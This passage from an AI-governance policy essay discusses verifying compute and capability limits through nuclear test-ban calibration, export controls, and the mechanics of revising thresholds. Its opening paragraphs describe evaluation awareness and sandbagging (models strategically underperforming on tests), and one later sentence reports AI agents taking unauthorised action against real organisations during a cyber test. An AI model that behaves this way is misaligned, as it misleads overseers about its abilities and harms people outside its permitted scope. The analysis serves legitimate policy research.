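A model may also behave differently when its instructions look like a test. This is called evaluation awareness, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives it as one of three reasons not to rely on tests of the finished model. This can happen without anyone intending it, so even a government acting in good faith could present a misleading score. Testers can make a test look more like ordinary work, but in tests about weapons or cyberattacks, that means adding realistic details that may be secret.

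Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is the hardest case. Van der Weij and colleagues, cited by Harack and colleagues, found that language models can strategically underperform on tests. A developer could also train a model to show an ability only under conditions unknown to the testers. Harack and colleagues think it is unclear whether even skilled people with full access to the model would catch this without a lot of time and computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that a method for proving that testers have brought out a model's full ability is one to five years away, and adds that this may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

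Testers could compare a model's score with an estimate of how well it should perform. Harack and colleagues suggest using the developer's own algorithm to train small models on data that everyone knows to be clean, then estimating from them how a larger model should perform. A model that did much worse than the estimate would look suspicious. But this method needs access to the algorithm, which may be the most sensitive thing the developer has. Testers could make a cruder estimate from the amount of training compute, but even models from the same company vary too much in efficiency for this to work well, and a poor score could simply mean that the training run went badly.

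Harack and colleagues mention that if none of this is reliable enough, governments could cap the size of models somewhat below the smallest that could pose a serious threat. Governments would then again have to choose a number without knowing at what size models become dangerous.

### Published tests and secret ones

Developers can train on a published test, deliberately or because the questions end up in their data. A government that wanted to hide an ability could also study the test and prepare its model to fail it. Harack and colleagues therefore want the testing machinery to be public but the questions to be private, with each major state keeping some tests entirely to itself.

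The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the choice of tests can matter. On the tests its developer chose to report, it was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) used its own set of tests, some of them unpublished, and found it to be about eight months behind. The contrast is clearest in software engineering, where DeepSeek V4 Pro was 7 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a well-known public test and 34 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. The larger gap doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on the public test, because the two tests involve different kinds of work and scores on the public one are high enough to leave little room for a gap. CAISI fixed its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones that made the model look worst.

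DeepSeek had a commercial reason to report high scores, and an American agency might like to find that Chinese models lag. Under a ban on capable models, the developer would instead want a low score, and its rival might welcome a high one that forced the developer to stop. China could repeat CAISI's public tests to check whether the results were fair, but it would have to take the PortBench result on trust.

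Secret tests about weapons or cyberattacks create another problem, because good questions can reveal dangerous knowledge. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon would show the other government which steps the testers consider difficult and what they think the right answers are. ExploitBench avoids this by using 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser that already have fixes. A test built on unfixed flaws would be more realistic, but running it on a rival's computers could reveal flaws that the rival could use in attacks.

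A tester can also use the tests to spy on the model's owner. Harack and colleagues give the example of checking whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, which would reveal a possible weakness in the owner's forces. China would want to inspect the American questions before allowing them to be run on Heron, and the Americans would not want to show them. A second set of checks could test whether the questions were harmless, but each side would want to inspect those checks too.

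Harack and colleagues don't claim to have solved this, but they suggest that assessors from neutral countries might see more of each side's material than either rival would show the other. The testing state could also commit to its questions by publishing a hash of them before it knows how anyone will check them, so that it couldn't swap them if the other side's checks later showed that they went beyond their declared purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify* raises the more speculative possibility of the two states jointly building an AI system that they both trust to run the test.

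Organisations that aren't trying to break into each other's hardware can already run tests that keep both the model and the questions hidden. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes one such test, run with the non-profit's own software. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined to develop similar methods, according to CAISI's *Announcement*. But the more a setup hides from the testers, the harder it is for them to bring out a model's best performance. Good testers look at failed attempts, change their approach and sometimes train the model further. If the hardware releases only a score, they can't tell whether Heron failed because the task was too hard or because the instruction was badly worded.

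### Governments that already test models

National AI institutes have some experience of working together. UK AISI has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and has run joint tests with its American counterpart. An international network of such bodies met in Seoul in 2026 to continue work on best practice, and has published a list of key practices and open questions. This work could give a treaty shared methods and people who know how to use them. It is weaker evidence that rival states would trust each other's tests, because Britain and the United States are close allies and neither needed to protect Kimi K3 from the other.

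CAISI's tests of Chinese models look more like the case of Heron. Z.ai and DeepSeek publish their models' parameters, so CAISI downloaded them and ran the models on its own servers. The companies never saw the unpublished questions and couldn't switch models during the test. CAISI also reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check that it had set the models up properly. That check wouldn't work against a government that published falsely low scores, because a bad setup would also lower CAISI's results and seem to confirm them.

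This kind of testing needs no agreement between governments, but it depends on what the developer publishes. When CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot AI had released the model but not yet its parameters. Because of how the model was hosted, the testers ran only some of their cyber tests and based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. In August, Z.ai held back the parameters of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. A secret government project would presumably publish nothing. China also can't test the leading American models this way, because the companies that make them keep the parameters private.

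### Outsiders inside the companies

Outside testers have had the deepest access under arrangements between American companies and evaluators those companies chose. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it lets the evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports.

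Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, had argued in September that outsiders need this kind of access because some of the worst risks could arise inside a company long before it has a finished model to test. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its argument applies more strongly to a rival government, which could use a model in secret and never release it.

Testers might handle secrets as METR did in an earlier pilot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. METR said that, apart from the redactions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. A treaty's inspectors could make the same kind of statement, so that a government would know whether the missing material mattered without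 seeing it, though it would still have to trust the inspectors.

These arrangements show that a company can let outsiders examine its work closely and still protect some secrets, but they are very new. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The companies also invited these evaluators in, and METR isn't trying to build a competing model. A Chinese official with an employee's access at Anthropic could take home knowledge worth more to China than the test result. An evaluator from a neutral country would be easier to accept, but each government would have to believe that the other hadn't recruited the evaluator as a spy.

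The United States and China have so far agreed to something much more modest. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and agreed to create a channel for discussing AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) adds that they will speed up work on military crisis communications. Mutual testing might well need the incident channel. UK AISI has disclosed that AI agents took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. If American officials were testing a Chinese model and it broke into a real network in China, they would want a quick way to explain that it wasn't an attack.

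## Why negotiated lines can hold: focal points and the 150-kiloton test limit

Governments that can't rely on each other's capability tests may have to settle for a compute limit set only by agreement. Agreed limits with no basis in nature have sometimes lasted for decades. The American economist Thomas Schelling explained how in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966).

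Schelling asked several dozen people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they hadn't arranged a place or time and couldn't communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Many other places would have worked as well, but people chose the station because they expected the other person to choose it too. Schelling called an option that people choose for this reason a focal point.

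Focal points also give bargainers a place to stop. Someone who has been demanding 60 per cent of a sum can retreat to 50 per cent and hold out there, because both sides can see that an even split is special. If the same person retreats to 49 per cent, the other side has no reason to expect them to stop there rather than at 48, and will keep pressing.

Schelling applied the same reasoning to limits in war. In the Second World War, the armies fighting in Europe did not use poison gas against each other in battle. Both sides could recognise "no gas" as a limit without discussing it. A rule allowing a little gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, and each answer would have invited another exception.

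### Whether a power of ten is conspicuous enough

In another of Schelling's puzzles, 41 people each had to name a sum of money, hoping to match a partner's choice. All but three named a power of ten, yet only 12 chose the most popular answer, $1 million.

A compute limit would probably have the same strength and weakness. If a treaty set the limit at 10^24 FLOP and one government asked for 2 × 10^24 to allow a useful project, the others could reasonably ask why the next request wouldn't be for 3 × 10^24. Small concessions would therefore look dangerous, which would help protect the limit. But 10^25 is just as round as 10^24, and the proposed bans already include several powers of ten. A rule of "no gas" has no equally simple alternative close to it. The AI equivalent would be a ban on all training, which the draft treaties don't propose.

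Whether a threshold is a round number also depends on the counting rule, since a training run of 10^25 FLOP under one convention is 5 × 10^24 under another. Precedent can make a number stand out too, but the European and Californian thresholds are different powers of ten.

### How the limit came to be 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is an example of rival states keeping to a limit not derived from a physical constant. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It bans underground tests of nuclear weapons with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a kiloton is 10^12 calories, roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.

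American officials had first considered limiting the strength of a test's seismic signal, which the other side could record from abroad. In March 1974 two advisers to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, set out options at several seismic magnitudes. But explosions of very different sizes can produce the same signal, depending on the rock. *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*, by Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, says that a limit of magnitude 4.5 would allow tests of about 5 kilotons in hard rock or 50 in soft rock.

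The Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974) favoured a limit of seismic magnitude 5.8, with five larger tests a year allowed for a limited period. Kissinger (1974), in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, told the agencies that the president would instead accept a yield limit of at least 100 kilotons. The Soviet Union would have to supply geological information and test only at specified sites. A yield limit would treat both countries equally, but checking it would require converting seismic signals into kilotons.

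Accounts conflict on how negotiators reached 150 kilotons. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) report that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Kissinger then raised the offer because James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, insisted on at least 150. General Ernest Graves, who worked on the American weapons programme, remembered the first proposal as 50 kilotons. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, the Soviet negotiator Timerbaev (2007) recounts a story from a former Kissinger aide that the US military wanted 600 kilotons, Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister agreed on 200, and Nixon then asked for 150.

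According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from one of the summit meetings, Kissinger told the leaders that the United States had proposed 150 kilotons and a single threshold. Brezhnev accepted, calling this "a big concession on our part". The sources therefore agree that 150 was an American figure but disagree on whether it began as a higher or a lower one.

Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could readily have monitored limits of 75, 100 or 150 kilotons, so monitoring doesn't explain the choice of 150. Van der Vink and Paine think negotiators chose it mainly because it would do little harm to the American weapons programme. The limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage, because large tests in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union could test on a remote Arctic island. Graves wanted a higher limit because testing helped designers make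 warheads lighter, and a lighter warhead needs a smaller and cheaper missile.

Both sides also agreed to delay the limit until 31 March 1976, and until then each could test weapons of any size underground. The United States used the interval to test new warheads with yields two to seven times the coming limit. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had warned that a threshold ban would be "essentially a cosmetic agreement with little real significance".

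Roundness didn't determine the number, since 100 was a rounder option and wasn't chosen. Simplicity had more influence on the form of the limit. Soviet agencies had wanted separate quotas for different yields, with one or two tests above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on for smaller tests. Timerbaev recalls that such a scheme would have needed stricter monitoring than Moscow was ready to accept. The leaders instead chose a single yield limit with no quotas.

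Weapon designers couldn't predict yields exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. Scowcroft, in *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*, instructed the American negotiator not to say how large a "slight" breach could be. He also confirmed that American designers would aim for yields right up to 150 kilotons, so some tests were likely to go over.

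### From a tremor to a yield

Seismologists usually measured Soviet tests from P waves, the first waves to arrive, which travel through the body of the earth. The magnitude is based on the logarithm of the ground motion, adjusted for distance. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give this relation for large explosions in Nevada:

log₁₀ Y = 1.25m − 4.95

Y is the yield in kilotons and m is the magnitude. Because the relationship between them is logarithmic, an error of only 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third.

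The relation came mainly from American tests in Nevada, where the rock deep below the test site is unusually hot and absorbs much of the P waves' energy. The rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is older, colder and more solid, so it transmits the waves well. An explosion there produced a larger signal abroad than an equal explosion in Nevada. Seismologists therefore had to subtract a correction, called the bias, from the Soviet magnitude before applying the Nevada relation.

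The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had magnitudes of about 6.2. Without a correction, the formula gives 1.25 × 6.2 − 4.95 = 2.80, and 10^2.80 is about 630 kilotons. The result depends heavily on the size of the correction:

| Correction subtracted from magnitude 6.2 | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 173 kilotons |

American scientists had good evidence of the problem before the treaty existed. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Surface waves offered another check, because they mostly bypass the hot rock under Nevada. For 33 Soviet explosions, Evernden and Marsh found that uncorrected P-wave estimates were three to four times as high as estimates from surface waves. They estimated the bias at Semipalatinsk to be 0.45.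 In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, reported calculations that used a bias of 0.35 and somewhat different data and methods. These gave an average yield of 150 kilotons for the six largest Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk.

### The accusations

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. President Carter's administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel unanimously agreed that the centre's estimates needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

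That caution made false accusations much more likely. If the true bias was 0.4 and analysts subtracted 0.2, a legal 150-kiloton test would have looked like a test of about 267 kilotons. From 1981 to 1990, the executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Others left out the word "likely". The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), for example, referred simply to Soviet violations.

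Some of the suspicion was reasonable. The largest explosions in Kazakhstan grew markedly about two years after the treaty was signed. If the earlier ones had been at the limit, the later ones must have been above it. But the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests there from the Arctic, and the earlier tests may have been well below the limit.

Measurement error added to the confusion. American officials said their estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Even with a perfect correction, about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would appear to exceed the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests,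 about as many appeared to exceed the limit.

A Pentagon witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to be within the 150-kiloton limit, and a similar chance of appearing to exceed 600. A government planning to cheat couldn't count on measurement error working in its favour.

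As a remedy, the original treaty required each side to give the other the yields of two past tests in each geologically distinct area, so that the other could calibrate its formula for that area. But the exchange depended on ratification, and senators hesitated to ratify the treaty because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately. The two countries therefore observed the limit for years without the data their negotiators had considered essential for checking it. Even if the exchange had taken place, the treaty gave neither side a way to confirm the yields the other reported.

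### The joint experiment of 1988

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The two governments had agreed that both yields should be between 100 and 150 kilotons.

The Americans used a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drilled a hole about ten metres from the one containing the bomb and lowered an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and instruments recorded how quickly the cable shortened. Close to a nuclear explosion, a larger yield produces a faster shock wave, so engineers could calculate the yield from the wave's speed and the properties of the rock. An error of one metre in the distance to the cable could change an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons.

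The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX measured the American explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, as planned. American officials said that the test had complied with the treaty. A reading of 163 for a true yield of 140 is well within CORRTEX's stated uncertainty, a factor of 1.3, but the episode showed how easily measurement error could make a compliant country appear to have violated the treaty.

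Using earlier calibration curves, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated the Soviet explosion's yield from seismic data at 113 kilotons, which was within the agreed range. *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions* reports that, assuming the yields were as agreed, the two experiments supported the bias of 0.3 to 0.4 that seismologists had already estimated.

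The experiments therefore mostly confirmed what many seismologists had been saying for years. They also gave each government a measurement its own people had made on the other's territory. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation in 1974, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that both sides came away more confident that they could verify the limit.

A new protocol in 1990 required each country to announce its tests in advance. For explosions above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the yield on site and record the signal at three seismic stations inside the testing country. It could also send inspectors to tests above 35 kilotons. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it.

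Better measurement was only part of the reason. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since 1985, was far more willing than his predecessors to admit foreign inspectors. Van der Vink and Paine, who favoured a complete ban on testing, argue that American officials had prolonged the dispute to avoid one. Their argument has some support from a former Pentagon official, who wrote in 1988 that some colleagues saw the limits of CORRTEX as virtues because discussing it used up time.

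There was little chance to see how well the new system worked. Soviet scientists monitored two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992, but the last Soviet test was seven weeks before the protocol came into force. Ifft says he still doesn't know whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit.

### What a similar calibration could do for compute

Under a treaty on training compute, inspectors would have to estimate FLOP from evidence such as chip records and electricity use, and governments would have to judge what a model trained with that many FLOP could do.

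Joint calibration could help with the first. American and Chinese engineers could run the same training job in each other's data centres, using meters both had checked, and compare the readings with a known number of operations. They could then agree on a correction for each type of chip before either side accused the other. Judging by the test ban, they should calibrate before the limit takes effect and use the most likely correction rather than one that favours the accuser.

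A calibration between electricity use and FLOP would need updating more often than the one for nuclear tests. The relation between an explosion's yield and its seismic magnitude stays essentially fixed for a given site and type of rock, so a measurement at Semipalatinsk in 1988 could also improve estimates of explosions there ten years earlier. New chips, number formats and software would keep changing the relation between electricity and FLOP, so engineers would have to repeat their tests.

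No calibration would keep the second conversion accurate for long, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. On a smaller scale, the 150-kiloton limit also came to restrict weapons development less, even though a kiloton was still the same amount of energy. Designers got better at using smaller tests to predict how a large weapon would perform, and more accurate missiles made very large warheads less important. This probably made the limit easier to keep, since neither side gave up much by observing it. But a ban meant to prevent superintelligence would fail if progress loosened its limit in the same way.

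The 150-kiloton test limit is only modest evidence that a compute limit would hold. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out about 500 tests between the limit taking effect and the treaty's ratification, and neither openly claimed the right to exceed 150 kilotons. But they had finished many of their largest tests before the limit took effect. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would forbid training at a scale that companies already use, so they would be much more tempted to cross it.

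### Two numbers that trade against each other

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which a group of exporting governments set up in 1987, uses two round numbers. Its members normally refuse to export a missile that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. A simple nuclear warhead weighed roughly 500 kilograms, and 300 kilometres was far enough to matter strategically in a small region.

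A missile can fly further with a lighter load, so a manufacturer can describe the same missile as inside or outside the limits. China said its M-11 missile could fly about 280 kilometres with an 800-kilogram load. American officials argued that it could fly more than 300 kilometres with a 500-kilogram load, and the United States imposed sanctions over transfers of M-11 technology to Pakistan. In 1994 China agreed to judge missiles by their "inherent capability", which meant how far they could fly with a 500-kilogram load, whatever load the manufacturer advertised.

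AI developers can make a similar trade by training a model with less compute and using more when they run it. But engineers can calculate a missile's range with a 500-kilogram payload from its design, whereas nobody can calculate as reliably how much a model will gain from extra compute at inference.

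## Limits that are revised or set relative to current practice

The United States has repeatedly revised its limits on the export of powerful computers, unlike the 150-kiloton limit, which never changed. These export limits are the longest record of a government restricting computing power by a number that no physical fact determines. Officials choosing them faced much the same problem as those choosing a training threshold, although the export limits apply to a machine's speed and a training threshold applies to the total operations in a run.

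### Computer export limits since the 1990s

In the early 1990s US officials rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which they calculated from a machine's design. Any computer above 195 MTOPS counted as a supercomputer. In 1994 the United States and Japan, the main manufacturers, raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS.

From 1996 the limit depended on where the buyer was. Close allies could buy almost anything without a licence, while a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan faced two limits, 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. These are the civilian limits that successive presidents announced for that group:

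| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, and it tripled in the five months to January 2001. Ordinary products kept exceeding it. In 1999 Apple's new desktop computer was over the 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers, and Apple boasted about this in its advertising.

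The government has also changed the unit of measurement. In 2006 it replaced MTOPS with "weighted teraflops", which count only high-precision operations and multiply them by 0.9 for one class of processor and 0.3 for the rest. In October 2022 it introduced another measure for AI chips, trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand, and set the limit at 4,800. Nvidia's A100 scores 312 × 16, or 4,992, so officials had apparently chosen the limit to cover that chip. The rule applied only to chips that also had fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on one of these, the H800. The government dropped the connection test in 2023.

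*Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, gave the government a method for choosing a performance limit for computer exports, based on a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the performance of the best computers that governments can't effectively control, for example because too many companies sell them. A limit below the floor costs exporters money without stopping anyone from getting the computers. The ceiling is the lowest performance that important military uses require. A limit above the ceiling lets rivals buy computers powerful enough for some of those uses. A sensible limit lies between the two, so none exists if the floor rises above the ceiling.

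Goodman and his co-authors put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and expected it to reach about 7,000 by 1997. The government's civilian limit of 7,000 MTOPS matched that forecast.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the decision in 1998. It found that the decision had relied heavily on the Stanford study, which offered little empirical evidence that such computers were uncontrollable. Nobody had asked the Stanford team to assess what countries of concern could do with them. By then, Congress had begun to require the president to submit a report justifying each increase in the level at which exporters had to notify the government. *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High-Performance Computer Controls* (GAO, 2002) found that the report for the increase to 190,000 MTOPS fell short of what the law required, particularly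 on military uses and their effect on national security. In 2000, the GAO had called the whole system ineffective because a buyer could link many slower computers together.

Officials had thus paid much more attention to the floor than to the ceiling. This is understandable, since anyone can look up which computers are on sale, and exporters had good reason to tell officials when a limit was outdated. The ceiling depended on secret military work and would sometimes have been a reason to refuse an increase.

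A sensible limit on training compute lies between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the largest run that somebody could complete without detection, and the ceiling is the least compute that could train a dangerous model, which nobody knows. A facility of 1,000 H100s, which is already hard to find from outside, could do about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40 per cent utilisation. By the Stanford method, MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would therefore be below the floor unless chip tracking and inspections could lower it. Faster chips raise the floor, as they did in the 1990s, and better algorithms lower the ceiling, so the range of sensible limits narrows.

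### Up or down

Anyone revising a compute threshold must first decide which models it should cover. The threshold must rise to keep covering only the most advanced models, but fall to keep covering every model with a given ability. The table shows both cases, starting from 10^25 FLOP and assuming that each year the largest training runs grow fivefold and efficiency triples.

| Years from the start | Keeping up with the largest runs | Holding capability constant |
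|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

After three years the two figures differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so an instruction to "keep the threshold up to date" means very little. Another reason to raise the figure, according to Erben and colleagues, is that a model can become less dangerous as society learns to defend itself, sometimes with the help of other models. Negotiators would find this effect hard to put in a formula.

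### Three ways to update a figure

Erben and colleagues describe three ways for a regulator to keep its threshold current, one of which is to tie it to the largest known training runs, for example by setting it at a tenth of the largest run's compute. The regulator then doesn't have to make a new decision for each update, but developers can't be sure what the threshold will be when they finish a model, and the formula doesn't account for better algorithms.

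Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run also encourages companies to choose what they disclose in order to move the threshold. If the largest known run is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 3 × 10^25. A company that announces a run of 10^27 raises the threshold to 10^26, so its models between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 escape scrutiny. A company that wanted regulation to burden its competitors more could keep the threshold low by keeping its largest run secret.

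The method fails if the threshold is a ban. With a limit of 10^25, the largest legal run is 10^25, so the formula would cut the limit to 10^24 at the next update and 10^23 at the one after. If an illegal run of 10^27 became known, the formula would raise the limit to 10^26 and make more training legal.

Another option is for the regulator to review the figure at set intervals, consulting companies and experts and then weighing technical progress, evidence of risk and its own workload. If it did so every six months, it would need to allow for the largest runs roughly doubling in size before the next review. Erben and colleagues warn that developers could time their projects around a known review date and choose what to disclose beforehand. The United States similarly hurried to test its larger warheads before the 150-kiloton limit took effect. A discovery could also make the figure obsolete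 soon after a review.

Under the last method, a permanent body of experts assesses the threshold continuously. Erben and colleagues lean towards this method because the staff would build knowledge that a committee that meets only occasionally lacks, and could respond quickly to a breakthrough. But it requires a capable institution, and a developer might suddenly find itself covered by the rules. A company could also still influence the next decision by choosing when to reveal a result, even if it never released the model. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could combine the methods, with emergency changes for breakthroughs and a minimum period between ordinary changes.

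Experts would still need a rule for choosing the new figure. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose changing the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than any earlier model. They don't think tests can reveal every danger, so they would use them only to measure how much methods had improved, and would add a large safety margin. If a score that once took 10^25 FLOP now takes 4 × 10^24, the limit would fall by at least 60 per cent. But if the most efficient model's developer had tuned it for the tests, the limit would fall too far.

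All these methods assume a regulator with authority over companies. Rival states have no regulator above them, and either could use the expert body to stall.

### How the Montreal Protocol changes its numbers

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, lets its members change the limits on chemicals it already covers through a procedure called adjustment. This is faster than an amendment, which is normally required to change a treaty and binds only the countries that ratify it. Adding a new chemical to the protocol requires an amendment.

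Panels of scientists and other experts report at least every four years. A member can then propose an adjustment, which the others must receive six months before they meet. They try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the proposal, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. Six months after formal notification, the new limit binds every member, including any that voted against it. A government that can't accept the change has to leave the treaty.

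The procedure has worked well. The original protocol would only have halved the production of CFCs, the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the century. In 1990 the members adjusted this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries. In practice, the members have adopted adjustments by consensus.

An AI treaty could separate its provisions in the same way, so that changing the ban or the inspection rules would require ratification but changing the FLOP figure would not. The counting rule would belong with the figure, because changing either can loosen the limit. The Montreal Protocol weights each tonne of a chemical by the damage it does to the ozone layer, and members can adjust both the weights and the limits without ratification.

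The precedent is weaker on voting. The United States and China probably wouldn't let other countries outvote them on something they consider vital to their security. They might accept a double majority that required both to agree, but that would give each a veto, as the draft by Scher and colleagues already does for its definitions. The chemical companies also found substitutes for CFCs, which made cuts cheaper as the members tightened the limits, but nothing similar is likely to make a government care less about having the most capable AI.

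### What happens if nobody agrees

When each side has a veto, what happens in a deadlock matters as much as the procedure for avoiding one. If the compute threshold stays the same, better algorithms loosen the limit every year, so a government that wants a looser limit can get one by refusing to negotiate.

The treaty could instead lower the limit automatically unless both sides agreed to stop the reductions. The government that wanted more training would then have to persuade the other. But the drafters would have to choose the rate of reduction in advance, even though estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold a year to many times that. The next table starts with a limit of 10^24 FLOP and gives its value three years later in effective compute, relative to the year of signing.

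| Treaty rule | If efficiency triples each year | If efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Limit stays fixed | 2.7 × 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Limit falls to a third each year | 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| Limit falls to a tenth each year | 2.7 × 10^22 | 10^24 |

Even the slower schedule would keep the limit much closer to its original meaning than a fixed figure would. If it turned out to be too strict, the two governments could agree to suspend it. But their inspectors' job would get harder every year. If the limit fell to a third of its value each year, it would drop from 10^24 to 10^22 in a little over four years, and runs that small are far below what anyone could detect from outside.

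Expiry is a more familiar default in arms control. The 1972 SALT interim agreement on strategic missiles lasted five years. When it expired in 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union said they would keep observing it while they negotiated a replacement. An expiry date forces governments to revisit the limit and makes a treaty easier to sign, because no government has to accept an uncertain figure permanently.

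Letting a limit expire would be more dangerous for AI than for missiles. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, points out that an international agreement could leave a large amount of compute that nobody was using to improve AI. If the agreement collapsed, developers could immediately use all of it to improve AI. Software improvements would also accumulate if the treaty delayed training runs but allowed research on methods. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls this a "software overhang". An expiring missile agreement released no comparable backlog, so expiry is a poor default for a compute limit unless the treaty also slows research or chip production.

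### Limiting a share instead of a total

Because absolute figures go out of date, some people have proposed limiting how developers divide their compute. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the arrival of more capable AI. The AI Futures Project responded with several options. One would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making AI more capable.

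Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, developed a proposal of this kind in November. Companies would first publish how they use their compute, with an outside auditor checking the figures. They would then move compute away from capabilities research and development (R&D), which covers training more capable models, experiments to improve algorithms, and preparing data. This is the example in the text of the proposal:

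| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Serving customers | 19 per cent | 51 per cent |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4 per cent | 11 per cent |
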